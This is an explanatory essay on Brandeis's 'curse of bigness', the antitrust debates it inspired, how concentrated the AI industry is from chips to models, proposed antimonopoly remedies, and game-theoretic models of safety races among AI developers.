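# The "curse of bigness" and the concentration of artificial intelligence

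## What Brandeis meant by the phrase, and how Tim Wu revived it

"The curse of bigness" goes back to a 1913 article by the American lawyer Louis Brandeis about the harm he believed very large companies do to industry and self-government. Critics now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and own much of the compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run them. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier labs. Antitrust law restrains monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. The main American statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts of 1914. Lawyers have argued for more than a century over whether a company's size should matter under antitrust law, or only its conduct.

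Brandeis was a Boston lawyer close to President Woodrow Wilson when he wrote *A Curse of Bigness* (1913), one of a series of articles on the country's leading bankers. Harper's Weekly printed it that winter, and in 1914 it became chapter VIII of his book *Other People's Money, and How the Bankers Use It*. Wilson put him on the Supreme Court in 1916. The more familiar wording, *The Curse of Bigness*, is the title of a 1934 collection of his papers.

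The phrase covers three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a company becomes less efficient past a certain size. The second is that the largest companies of the time had grown more by buying rivals and controlling finance than by being good at their business. The third is that private power on such a scale endangers democracy.

### Size and efficiency

Brandeis made the economic case most fully in *Trusts and Efficiency* (1912), an article for Collier's Weekly about the trusts, which had brought competing firms under common control. Every line of business, he wrote, has a "unit of greatest efficiency". A company reaches it when the disadvantages of further growth balance the advantages, and growing beyond that point makes the company less efficient. The size varies between industries and firms, and can be found only through experience. Brandeis thought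 there was always a limit because a company depends on the judgment of its chief executive, and good organization can stretch one person's attention only so far.

Brandeis drew his evidence largely from federal investigations. Standard Oil had controlled about 87 percent of the American oil business for a generation, yet the Commissioner of Corporations estimated its advantage in refining over independent firms at about a quarter of a cent a gallon, and at most half a cent. The Tobacco Trust allowed a clearer comparison because the same managers ran all its departments. In 1908 it earned 4 percent on its cigar business, where it held an eighth of the trade, and 103.5 percent on its smoking-tobacco subsidiaries, where it held three quarters. Control of the market was a much more plausible explanation for the gap than managerial skill. Brandeis's list of leather and paper trusts with very low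 share prices is weaker evidence, because promoters had often issued far more stock than the mills were worth.

He also argued that no one had time to direct dozens of companies well. In *The Inefficiency of the Oligarchs* (1914), he named the three men who really directed the New Haven railroad during its decade of decline. J. P. Morgan had a hand in directing 48 other corporations, George F. Baker 48 and William Rockefeller 37.

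The socialist editor Daniel De Leon replied to the Collier's article within weeks. In *Brandeis and Efficiency* (1912), he granted that a company can grow without becoming efficient, but asked whether the efficiency that human progress demands is possible without size. Brandeis had already said that no American industry needed a monopoly to reach its greatest efficiency. But his claim was about the industries of 1912, and on his own theory only experience could show whether it held for a new industry.

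### How the giants grew

"A Curse of Bigness" is mostly about how businesses became so large. J. P. Morgan & Co. had told the Pujo Committee, a House committee investigating the concentration of credit, that big business required big banks and cooperation among them. Brandeis examined the accounts to see what the large stock and bond issues had paid for.

In the fourteen years to June 1912, the Union Pacific railroad and its auxiliary lines issued about $375 million in securities. In that time they spent about $192 million on equipment, new line and other improvements, and earnings could have covered nearly all of it. The securities mainly financed purchases of stock in other railroads. By November 1913, one group of those holdings, bought for about $130 million, was worth about $88 million. The New Haven railroad had 2,017 miles of line in 1899 and 1,997 in 1913, but its capital liabilities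 rose from $80 million to $426 million. It spent more than $200 million of the increase on stock in some 121 other companies, and Brandeis argued that it had broken state or federal law in acquiring practically every one of them.

Brandeis's best example came from the steel industry. In 1901 the promoters of United States Steel bought out Andrew Carnegie with securities worth about $447 million, although a generous official estimate put his company's tangible assets below $198 million. Brandeis called the difference a bribe to remove the most efficient steelmaker in the world.

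The trusts then struggled to hold what they had bought. United States Steel's share of American steel ingots and castings fell from 65.7 percent in 1901 to 54.3 percent in 1910. The Sugar Trust refined 90 percent of American sugar in 1892 and 42 percent in 1912. These figures support Brandeis's view that the trusts had no great advantage in cost. They also suggest that a firm's dominance declines on its own when it cannot keep buying its challengers, which helps explain why his remedies aimed at combination. He wanted the people who proposed a combination to have to justify it, and he backed a federal commission's proposal that no railroad should buy another without government approval. He did not ask for a cap on size. In the Collier's Weekly article, he stressed that neither the Sherman Act nor the bills to strengthen it prohibited "mere size", though under the bills a combination in restraint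 of trade with more than 30 percent of the country's business would count as unreasonable unless its makers could explain it.

### Private power and self-government

Brandeis worried more about control of other people's money than about wealth itself. Elsewhere in *Other People's Money* he wrote that the fortune of the Astors, a New York family, was regrettable but no danger to liberty because it was "static", meaning that the family had only the income from its own property. Morgan and his associates controlled the savings of others. They sold stocks and bonds, and had also come to direct the railroads that issued those securities, the life insurers that bought them and the banks that held the public's deposits. Each function was useful in separate hands. Brandeis compared their union to Augustus's gradual takeover of Rome, and recalled that the framers of the Constitution had separated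 the powers of government because they feared the same thing.

This argument relies more on analogy than on evidence, and it has the fewest figures of any part of Brandeis's case. From it he drew a political choice between "regulating monopoly" and "regulating competition", which he set out in *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, also from 1913. Supporters of regulating monopoly would leave the trusts intact and have officials make them behave. Brandeis was among the supporters of regulating competition, who held that no method of regulation could remove the menace of private monopoly, and that if some industry ever did need a monopoly, the public should own it.

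Brandeis considered bigness a curse chiefly when the people living under it had no say, so he could still admire a very large business. One he admired was England's Cooperative Wholesale Society, which ran flour mills, a shoe factory, steamers and a bank. It turned over about $150 million a year, more than the gross receipts of all but two American railroads. Its directors answered, through local societies, to 2,750,000 people with one vote each, an arrangement Brandeis called industrial democracy.

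### The dissent of 1921

Brandeis's support for competition also had limits, as his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Column Co. v. United States* (1921) shows. The defendants were 365 separate hardwood lumber companies that had about 470 mills in eighteen states and together cut about a third of the country's hardwood. Under their "Open Competition Plan," they sent details of their stocks, production, sales and prices to a central office, where a statistician prepared summaries and a market letter to send back to them.

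The majority held the Plan illegal. It quoted letters and minutes that urged the mills not to run night shifts, and replies from members who thanked the office for higher prices. During 1919, prices for varieties of oak rose by 33 to 296 percent. The case counts against any theory that treats large firms as the danger, since hundreds of small ones seem to have done what a monopolist does. The majority conceded that prices were climbing everywhere that year and that wet weather may have cut production, so it is less certain how much of the rise the firms caused.

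Brandeis saw isolated sawmills trying to learn what big companies and city dealers already knew. He wrote that nobody had coerced anyone and that the members had filed every report with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He allowed that the Plan might have raised prices but thought this irrelevant, because a combination's illegality lay "not in its effect upon the price level, but in the coercion thereby effected". The Court had recently let a single corporation control half the steel industry, and he warned that if small rivals could not cooperate, they might merge into another trust.

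### Bork and the consumer welfare standard

A test that sets price aside is nearly the opposite of the one American courts later adopted. Lina Khan, then a law student, traced the change in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. Through the 1960s, judges and officials believed that a market with a few large sellers would be less competitive than one with many. They thought large sellers could coordinate quietly, keep newcomers out, and drive hard bargains with customers, suppliers and workers. So courts blocked mergers based on the market structure they would produce.

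The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers based mainly at the University of Chicago, rejected this in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that an industry's structure reflects the cheapest way to make its product, and that the threat of new entrants restrains even a dominant firm. Robert Bork made the most influential version of the argument in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*, where he wrote that the only legitimate goal of antitrust was consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted his language the next year. Under the consumer welfare standard that followed, mergers and business conduct are judged by their effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality.

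Bork used "consumer welfare" to mean the welfare of society as a whole, including the owners of monopolies, as Hovenkamp (2021) and other antitrust scholars have pointed out. When a monopolist raised its prices, he counted the extra money its remaining customers paid as a transfer between two groups of consumers, not as a loss. Courts mostly ignored this definition and looked at what buyers paid.

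The standard has serious defenders. Ginsburg (2023), a federal judge who joined the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1983, called its acceptance a hard-won victory and described its aim as efficient markets with lower prices and better products. Size can serve that aim, because a company that spreads a large fixed cost over more customers can charge each of them less. A rule against size would make those customers pay more. Khan acknowledged that even Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, came to support an antitrust policy centered on prices during the inflation of the 1970s.

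### Wu's book and its critics

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, published *The Curse of Bigness: Antitrust in the New Gilded Age* in 2018. It became a central text of the neo-Brandeisian movement, which wants antitrust law to limit private power as well as high prices. Wu argued that forty years of lax enforcement had recreated the economy and politics of the original Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of the trusts. In an interview with ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, he described antitrust as "a kind of constitutional check on private power". He also linked concentrated industry to the rise of fascism, though he admitted that nobody fully understands what causes fascist movements and that he was relying partly on instinct.

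His program starts with mergers, as Brandeis's did. He would ban any merger that leaves a market with fewer than four major firms, and open the review of very large mergers to the public. *Book Review* (2018), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists his other proposals, among them a new wave of major lawsuits, breakups of companies too large to tolerate, and an end to the consumer welfare standard. Wu prefers breakups to court-supervised promises of good behavior because breakups, unlike promises, don't need an office to police them for years. His leading candidate for a breakup was Facebook, which he wanted to separate from Instagram and WhatsApp.

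The most detailed attack came from Stapp (2018), in *Tim Wu's Morality Play*. Stapp pointed out that large firms pay better than small ones, offer better benefits, lay off fewer workers and spend more on research. This is a good answer to anyone who romanticizes small business, but it is less relevant to market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, since an industry can have ten large companies competing hard. On concentration, Stapp cited the airlines, which lost $35 billion between 1979 and 2014 while fares fell by about a third. Most of those years came before the mergers that left three big traditional carriers, so the figures don't show that the mergers were harmless. His point about measurement is harder to refute. Amazon had 49 percent of American online retail and 5 percent of all retail, so a rule based on market share gives opposite answers depending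 on which market a judge picks.

Lawyers complain that "bigness" gives courts no workable test. The think tank ITIF, in *Why Consumer Welfare Standard Should Remain Bedrock Antitrust Policy* (2018), objected to the attack on size as such and to the "host of new factors" that reformers wanted antitrust to weigh. Wu (2018), in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?*, answered that judges could ask whether a company's conduct is an ordinary part of competition or is meant to suppress or destroy it, a question already present in antitrust doctrine. Melamed and Petit (2018) replied that he had misunderstood how the law works under the consumer welfare standard. Steinbaum and Stucke proposed instead an "effective competition" standard, which aims to disperse private power wherever it gathers, including in labor markets. They noted that courts and scholars read the existing standard inconsistently too,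 and Bork's private meaning for "consumer" supports that point. Wu's test, however, concerns conduct and intent, so a firm that grew huge without suppressing competition would pass it. That leaves the political worry about sheer power without a legal rule, except where a merger or a breakup is in question.

### Khan on low prices

Khan had already addressed the objection that a big company does no harm if its prices are low. Her example was Amazon, which customers loved and whose highest yearly net income had been less than 1 percent of its sales. She argued that Amazon kept its profits thin as a strategy. Investors rewarded growth, so it could sell below cost for years and wear rivals down. Courts treated such pricing as harmful only if the seller could later raise prices enough to recover its losses, which lawyers call recoupment. Khan thought this requirement overlooked how an online platform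 recovers its losses. Amazon also ran the marketplace where its competitors sold, and could use what it learned about their sales to compete against them.

More broadly, she argued that a regulator who waits for prices to rise acts only after the firm has gained the power to raise them, when competition is much harder to restore. She proposed that the government either revive the older rules on below-cost pricing and on mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain, or accept the platform as a monopoly and make it serve everyone on fair terms, as the law has long required of railroads. Brandeis would have called the second approach regulating monopoly.

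Critics disputed Khan's economics. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, from the free-market think tank CEI, argued that she had misapplied the theory of two-sided markets, in which a business serves two groups at once and may sensibly charge one of them very little. Econlib's *Should Antitrust Be Used Against Amazon* praised her survey of the case law but found a "glaring hole" in its treatment of predatory pricing. Neither objection addresses her argument about timing. The movement soon had a chance to try its ideas in office, as Khan chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025 and Wu advised the White House on competition from 2021 to 2023.

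### Doctorow on competition and regulation

Brandeis asserted that officials could never control a private monopoly. In *Regulating, fast and slow* (2026), the writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow offers an explanation. He argues that two outside forces discipline a company. Regulators are slow but can change the structure of a market, while competitors are quick and can take away customers the same day. Each force needs the other. If the government stops enforcing competition law, dominant firms buy their rivals or shut them out. If the rivals disappear, the remaining firms can afford more lawyers than the government and are few enough to agree on which rules to buy. This result is usually called regulatory capture, in which firms bend a regulator or its rules to serve their own interests.

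Doctorow pictures a competitive industry as a rabble of small firms that constantly argue over policy. The hardwood mills of 1919 do not fit this picture well, since 365 of them coordinated with the help of one statistician. But they lost in court, which fits his view that governments can still discipline small companies.

His remedy begins with interoperability, which here means making a product work with another company's product without that company's permission. He writes that the law now forbids people to reverse-engineer an app, even to add privacy protections. A large firm can therefore ignore Europe's privacy law, spend ten or fifteen years in the Irish courts and keep the profits in the meantime. If anyone could lawfully sell a tool that blocks the app's tracking, a competitor could start cutting into those profits at once. Users could protect themselves without giving up the service,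 and the company would have more reason to treat them well because it could no longer count on keeping them. A legislature could grant that right without deciding how big a company may be or which market Amazon is in.

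## How concentrated AI is, from chips to models

Stapp asked which market a judge should measure for Amazon. That question is even harder to settle for AI, because the industry is a chain of markets. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides it into four layers. Chips do the calculations. Cloud companies fill data centers with chips and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train models, and applications bring the models to users. When Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, asked ChatGPT for a joke, the application used an OpenAI model in Microsoft's data centers, running on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

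### Chips

Nvidia leads the first layer. Press estimates from 2023 gave it 80 to 95 percent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, and its recent accounts suggest that its position is still very strong. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), its gross margin was 74.8 percent, which means that about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue remained after the direct costs of what it sold. A better product can earn a margin that high for a while, but strong competitors would normally reduce it.

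A rival needs a manufacturer as well as a good design. Narechania and Sitaraman found that, as of 2024, only TSMC and Samsung could make chips this small and powerful. The machines that print the smallest chips came from one Dutch company, ASML, and cost up to $200 million each.

The main challenge to Nvidia comes from its customers. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because it designs its own chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Amazon also designs its own chips. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. If Google and Amazon weaken Nvidia's dominance in chips, they will strengthen their own position in data centers.

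### Cloud data centers

Those five companies, often called hyperscalers, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The cloud market as a whole is less concentrated. According to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26 percent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points in a year, and Google's had risen by three. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered the top ten for the first time.

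The main barrier is the cost of building. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate of $610 billion, which was already about triple what the four companies had spent two years before.

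Most frontier labs therefore rent computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, though it competes with both.

The companies that supply AI labs with chips and cloud computing often invest in them too. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, and Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on three such partnerships and found that the labs had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. A cloud company can thus gain from a lab's growth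 as both its supplier and its shareholder. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues more broadly that the cloud giants are best placed to benefit from AI because developers keep needing more compute.

This dependence does not amount to control. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that the big investors don't own these labs outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. The labs have also become rich enough to bargain. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. When its shares began trading on November 19, their closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

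### Models and applications

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) write in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the model layer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the market is an oligopoly, meaning it has only a few sellers. Brookings reports that he attributed this to the cost of developing models. Even Apple chose to rely on Google's models.

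The leading group is slightly wider when measured by compute use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI arm 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google may have been ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but hyperscalers owned most of the rest.

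Applications seem to be the most open layer, since a small company can build one by paying for access to another company's model. But that supplier may also be a competitor, because model providers build, buy and invest in applications themselves. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar providers from using prices, speed or quality of service to hold back the startups that depend on them. A newcomer also has to reach users. OpenAI already serves around a billion people, and Google can add its models to a search engine and a phone operating system that people use every day.

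Khan had already described this kind of dependence in her article on Amazon. As FTC chair, she warned in a May 2023 New York Times essay that AI could entrench the largest technology companies, because a handful of firms controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that startups needed. Wu's *The Age of Extraction* (2025) describes how platforms in general become powerful. They first attract businesses and users by being useful, then exploit the dependence this creates to take a growing share of the value. A model provider that copied its customers' best applications would closely fit this pattern.

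### Measuring concentration

Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new firm has 30 percent and adds 900 points to the index instead of their combined 500, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. A merger always raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10.

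The Justice Department and the FTC issued their current merger guidelines in 2023, and the Trump administration's enforcers kept them in February 2025. Under the guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. If a merger leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume the merger is harmful, and the companies have to show otherwise. The hypothetical merger easily meets both conditions. But the merged firm would be no larger than the existing number two and might compete harder with the leader, so it makes sense that companies can rebut the presumption.

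Concentration varies widely across the layers of AI. If Nvidia has even 80 percent of its market, its share alone adds 6,400 points to the index. The cloud shares that Haranas lists give an index of about 1,360, well under the threshold. That figure covers all business use of the cloud, including ordinary storage and databases, and the market for large clusters of AI chips may be much more concentrated.

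### Size, shared owners and political power

The HHI is calculated from market shares, so it doesn't measure absolute size. Four equal firms score 2,500 however large they are. Goldstein and Salib provide an example, though they don't intend it as support for Brandeis. They imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and have automated about 6 percent of the world economy. Competition from cheaper models keeps their profit margins near 1 percent, and they have no market power in the economist's sense. The essay nonetheless describes such companies as immensely powerful. An antitrust official looking for high prices would find nothing wrong, even though companies this large would worry anyone who shares Brandeis's concern about self-government.

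The index also counts Google and Anthropic as separate competitors, although Google owns part of Anthropic and rents compute to it. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The merger guidelines assess partial ownership separately, case by case. Brandeis thought such ties were central to the power of Morgan's circle. The parallel is imperfect because the cloud companies compete with each other and have backed rival labs, but it does show how influence can spread through an industry without mergers.

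Political influence is harder to measure. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that concentrating so much power in the hyperscalers could bring back the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age. One analyst put AI capital spending at 1.2 percent of American GDP in July 2025, which gives politicians a reason not to upset the companies spending the money. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any mental work people can do, a concentrated AI market would give its owners unprecedented power well beyond the economy.

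*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues against treating size itself as a threat and calls the familiar story that dominant firms stifle innovation mostly wrong. The pace of AI progress since 2023 supports this view of innovation, but it has little bearing on who should hold the resulting power.

### The antimonopoly program

Wu used Brandeis's phrase as the title of a book, but much of the case against concentrated AI is made in other terms. Zuckerman invokes the Gilded Age. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that "Big Tech" is trying to become "Big AI" through exclusionary practices. Narechania and Sitaraman use the word "antimonopoly" and take their remedies mainly from the law governing railroads, telephone networks and other utilities.

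They think antitrust lawsuits alone will come too late. A case can take years and addresses only one company's conduct, and courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over the past four decades. They would rather set rules in advance. They think waiting for the technology to settle down is a mistake, because the supply chain's basic structure is stable even while the models change quickly, and delay gives the companies time to entrench themselves.

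Narechania and Sitaraman's strongest proposal is to separate the layers. In 1906 Congress stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to keep them from favoring their own freight. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that rents out cloud compute could not sell models or applications. They like this rule partly because it is easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. They would let a company keep both its chip and cloud businesses if regulators found that the combination worked better.

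A milder alternative is a duty to serve all customers on equal terms and at published prices. Chip designers would have to treat buyers alike while chips are scarce, and cloud companies would have to offer outside developers the same terms as their own labs. To enforce this, officials would need to inspect business practices in detail, and customers might be afraid to report a supplier they can't do without. Other rules would make it easier to move work between clouds.

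The government could also provide compute through a public cloud. This would give researchers and startups an alternative to the big three, provided that the government owned the machines. If it bought capacity from Amazon or Microsoft instead, it would send them more money. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a cloud that universities, nonprofits and public bodies would own together, much like the cooperative that Brandeis admired in England.

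Separation could seriously weaken competition in models. Cloud companies' money helped build OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's two strongest rivals in models. A rule that barred Microsoft or Amazon from owning part of a lab might have left Google with less competition.

### Competition among models

The evidence against monopoly is strongest at the model layer. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The top models were also close together. OpenAI's best led Google's by 37 points, which meant that users would prefer its answer about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating the same amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. xAI had reached the top three within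 17 months of its founding.

GPT-4 was by then more than a year and a half old, so these figures show that others can catch up with an old model. They don't show 16 equal competitors, because OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra themselves saw economies of scale that could push the market toward greater concentration.

Goldstein and Salib go further and deny that AI models are a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. The usual argument for one is that training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little. They reply that the training cost should be compared with the size of the market. They consider a training run of perhaps $1 billion modest for a company expecting more than $13 billion in yearly revenue, and note that answering users' questions costs billions more.

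Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a developer with far less money can end up only slightly behind the leaders. Training methods improve so fast that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months, and each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, while GPT-4, a weaker model, had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible, but they note that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too. They argue that the railroads would not have been much of a natural monopoly either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

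They also doubt that a popular product gains an unbeatable lead from its users' data. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and practice environments than on records of users' conversations. But many attempts require a lot of computing, so the shift to reinforcement learning may make chips a bigger advantage and users a smaller one.

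Some of the most effective followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize, according to a congressional report covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The two Republican committee chairs behind the report consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work. A wider ban would also protect American labs from some of their cheapest competitors. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) suspects that the big American AI companies would welcome that protection.

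In a February 2025 essay, Khan drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, presenting its success as a warning that protected American giants were becoming complacent. Her argument is a modern version of Brandeis's claim that bigness causes inefficiency. American labs have kept the lead since then, so DeepSeek better supports the claim that smaller budgets can produce good models than the claim that large companies have stopped improving.

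Narechania and Sitaraman expected open models to help less than their supporters hoped. A free model still needs chips and a data center, and the owner of the data center can favor its own products. Dominant companies can also use openness to extend their reach. Google gave away the Android phone operating system, and the market ended up with two viable choices, Android and Apple's iOS.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models, and say in a footnote that the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated. Customers can have a real choice of models while most of those models run on hardware owned by the same few companies. That makes compute a better target for an antimonopoly rule than models. Regulating model prices as if they were a utility's would be hard to justify while they are falling on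 their own. OpenAI charged $10 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with its o3 model, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5 that followed in August 2025.

### If the boom ends

Today's competition depends on investors willing to fund companies with enormous costs. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash like those of the railroad era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893 bankrupted many railroads, Morgan reorganized several of the largest and gained much of the influence that Brandeis later attacked.

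A hyperscaler with profits from advertising, software or retail could survive an AI crash that ruined a lab or a small cloud company. John Dinsdale, the analyst behind the cloud figures, already expects consolidation among the newcomers, many of which will struggle to make a profit. A bust would also be difficult for merger officials, because the only buyer able to keep a failing lab running might be one of its largest suppliers. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to refuse any rescues large technology companies might request.

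### What enforcers have done

The clearest American action was the FTC's lawsuit in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose designs many other chipmakers use. Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships ended with the January 2025 staff report and no lawsuit. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI plan, told the agency to review investigations begun under Khan to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

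The Justice Department's case against Google's search monopoly also dealt with AI. The department first sought to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the demand in March 2025. That September, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini AI app. He refused to order the sale of its Chrome browser, and in his opinion he gave considerable weight to the new competition from AI chatbots.

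British officials examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no merger for them to review. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the duties that European law places on digital "gatekeepers". The next month it opened a case over Meta's plan to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, where a newcomer could otherwise reach users without building its own audience.

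## The safety argument for having few AI developers

The competition officials in these cases wanted more companies to compete in AI, but many people who worry about AI catastrophes see more competitors as a danger. They expect that more developers would mean more pressure to cut corners on safety, more chances for a disaster and an industry that is harder to police. Only the first argument depends on the developers being rivals, and each of the three has its own weaknesses.

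### Racing

Writers on AI safety use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

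Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 1 and all the teams know each other's capability, which is 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the runner-up. If the leader chose total safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that the runner-up could overtake it only by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent, although the leader would have chosen total safety if it had been alone.

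If capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). The average risk is therefore n/(n + 1), or 2/3 with two teams, 3/4 with three and 5/6 with five. A lone team has no reason to skimp on safety, so adding a second team creates most of the risk. Going from five teams to two lowers the risk by only 17 percentage points, and by the paper's formula, halving the enmity among five teams would lower it by about as much. The model therefore supports a single project more strongly than it supports an oligopoly.

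The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to µ while safety ranges from 0 to 1, so a high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. When µ is 4, the risk in the same example falls to 23 percent for two teams and 45 percent for five. Adding teams still raises the risk, and it also does so when teams don't know even their own capability.

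The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. At µ = 5, the risk is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. Real labs publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are probably closer to the case in which all teams know each other's capability.

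There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move.

Researchers disagree about what happens as the number of competitors grows. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk for everyone. Two players are the worst case, provided that they value winning less than they fear catastrophe. With more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. But the most reckless player determines how much caution the group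 can sustain, so a newcomer more reckless than the incumbents could cancel the benefit of having more players.

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026). They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Consolidation improves outcomes in some of the environments they study, as does a cautious public project, even though it adds a developer.

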